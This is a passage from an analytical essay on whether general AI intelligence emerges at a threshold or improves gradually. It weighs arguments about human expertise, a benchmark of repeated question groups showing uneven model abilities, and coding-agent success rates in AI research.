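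Krakauer and colleagues see human intelligence as doing "more with less". In one study they describe, monkeys needed long training by trial and error before their brains represented a task in a particular way. People could reach the same representation within minutes of having the task explained. If a half-built AI suddenly began to work when its tenth component was added, Krakauer and colleagues would want to look inside it before calling the result emergent, because they don't think a jump in performance is enough evidence.

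In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov replies that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a well-known experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Of the 15 who were not told that the story was relevant, only 3 found the solution.

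Kilov finds the same narrowness in experts. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than weaker players do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly a large store of specific patterns, and that an "archipelago of experts", perhaps millions of specialised modules, should also count as general intelligence.

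If Kilov is right, validating components is fairly easy, because a team can test each module in its own field. But his evidence does not fully support the comparison between people and a fixed collection of modules. When the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, 76% produced a complete or partial solution in one version of the experiment and everyone did in another. Many people could use the analogy but had failed to notice it. Kilov accepts that people sometimes transfer ideas between fields. People can also learn new skills, which a fixed collection of modules cannot.

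An archipelago also needs a component that chooses the right expert and combines the work of several. This component might be indispensable in a system with a thousand experts but would look useless with only one, so even Kilov's design could contain a part that a team cannot judge early.

A total score doesn't show how much a system depends on separate skills. A developer could test this by teaching the system a series of new tasks and recording how many examples each one requires. If the tenth task takes as many examples as the first, the system is probably collecting separate skills. If the number falls even for tasks that look different, the system is reusing something it has learned, as Krakauer and colleagues require.

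### Useful models with obvious gaps

Current AI is a test of the threshold view because it is both very capable and very uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance in the world finals of a programming contest and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among language models' recent achievements, but the same kind of model can miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

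These achievements count strongly against Goertzel and Wigmore's "tricky" synergy, which requires a simpler specialised program to beat a partly built general system at every task. Specialised programs still win at some tasks, such as chess, but no simple specialised program has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Ordinary synergy also looks less plausible than it did in 2011, since an AI with serious weaknesses can evidently do a great deal. A defender of the threshold view could reply that a low ability score does not mean a component is missing, so today's models may already have every component they need. But that would mean AI has already crossed the threshold and will now improve as gradualists expect.

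*Humanity's First Exam* shows the gaps in more detail, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. It uses questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and includes a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

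Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability. They note that a model that fails one question in a group usually gets the other three right every time. If failures on the four questions were independent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would get a whole group right 77.4% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time, and a missing ability should have made failures cluster much more. However, about half of the shortfall across all the models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts, and different models often failed on the same question. Some of these failures may reflect a narrow gap that the other questions in the group did not test.

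The people in the study also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody asked them to answer each one repeatedly. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each attempt and errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Occasional mistakes on easy questions are therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Similarly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, and argue that an obvious error does not by itself rule out outstanding general intelligence.

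The exam also provides some direct evidence that more reasoning does little to make up for poor vision. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. When Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on reasoning, the share of mathematical and symbolic groups it got entirely right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share of visual groups rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. By contrast, a long text can substitute for lasting memory on many tasks. Whether one ability can replace another seems to depend on the abilities and the task, so no single exponent in Fourati's formula is likely to be right for every case.

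Unevenness also limits what AI can do in longer projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research and where they still perform unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate without human help of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needs one task of each kind and the outcomes are independent, agents would complete it unaided about 20% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that rate only to 25%, while a 79% success rate in coding would raise it to 62%.

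The weaker ability is improving too. The agents' overall success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Human researchers can also do the parts that agents cannot, so a project does not have to fail because of one gap.

But the gap can still determine how fast the work goes. Suppose AI does some share of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, at 99% a hundred times, and when AI can do everything, people no longer limit the speed. Each new ability is useful as soon as it arrives, as gradualists expect, but closing the last gap can matter more than all the earlier progress. The usefulness of today's incomplete models is therefore good evidence that a general system can be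 useful before it is finished, but it does not rule out a large jump at the end.
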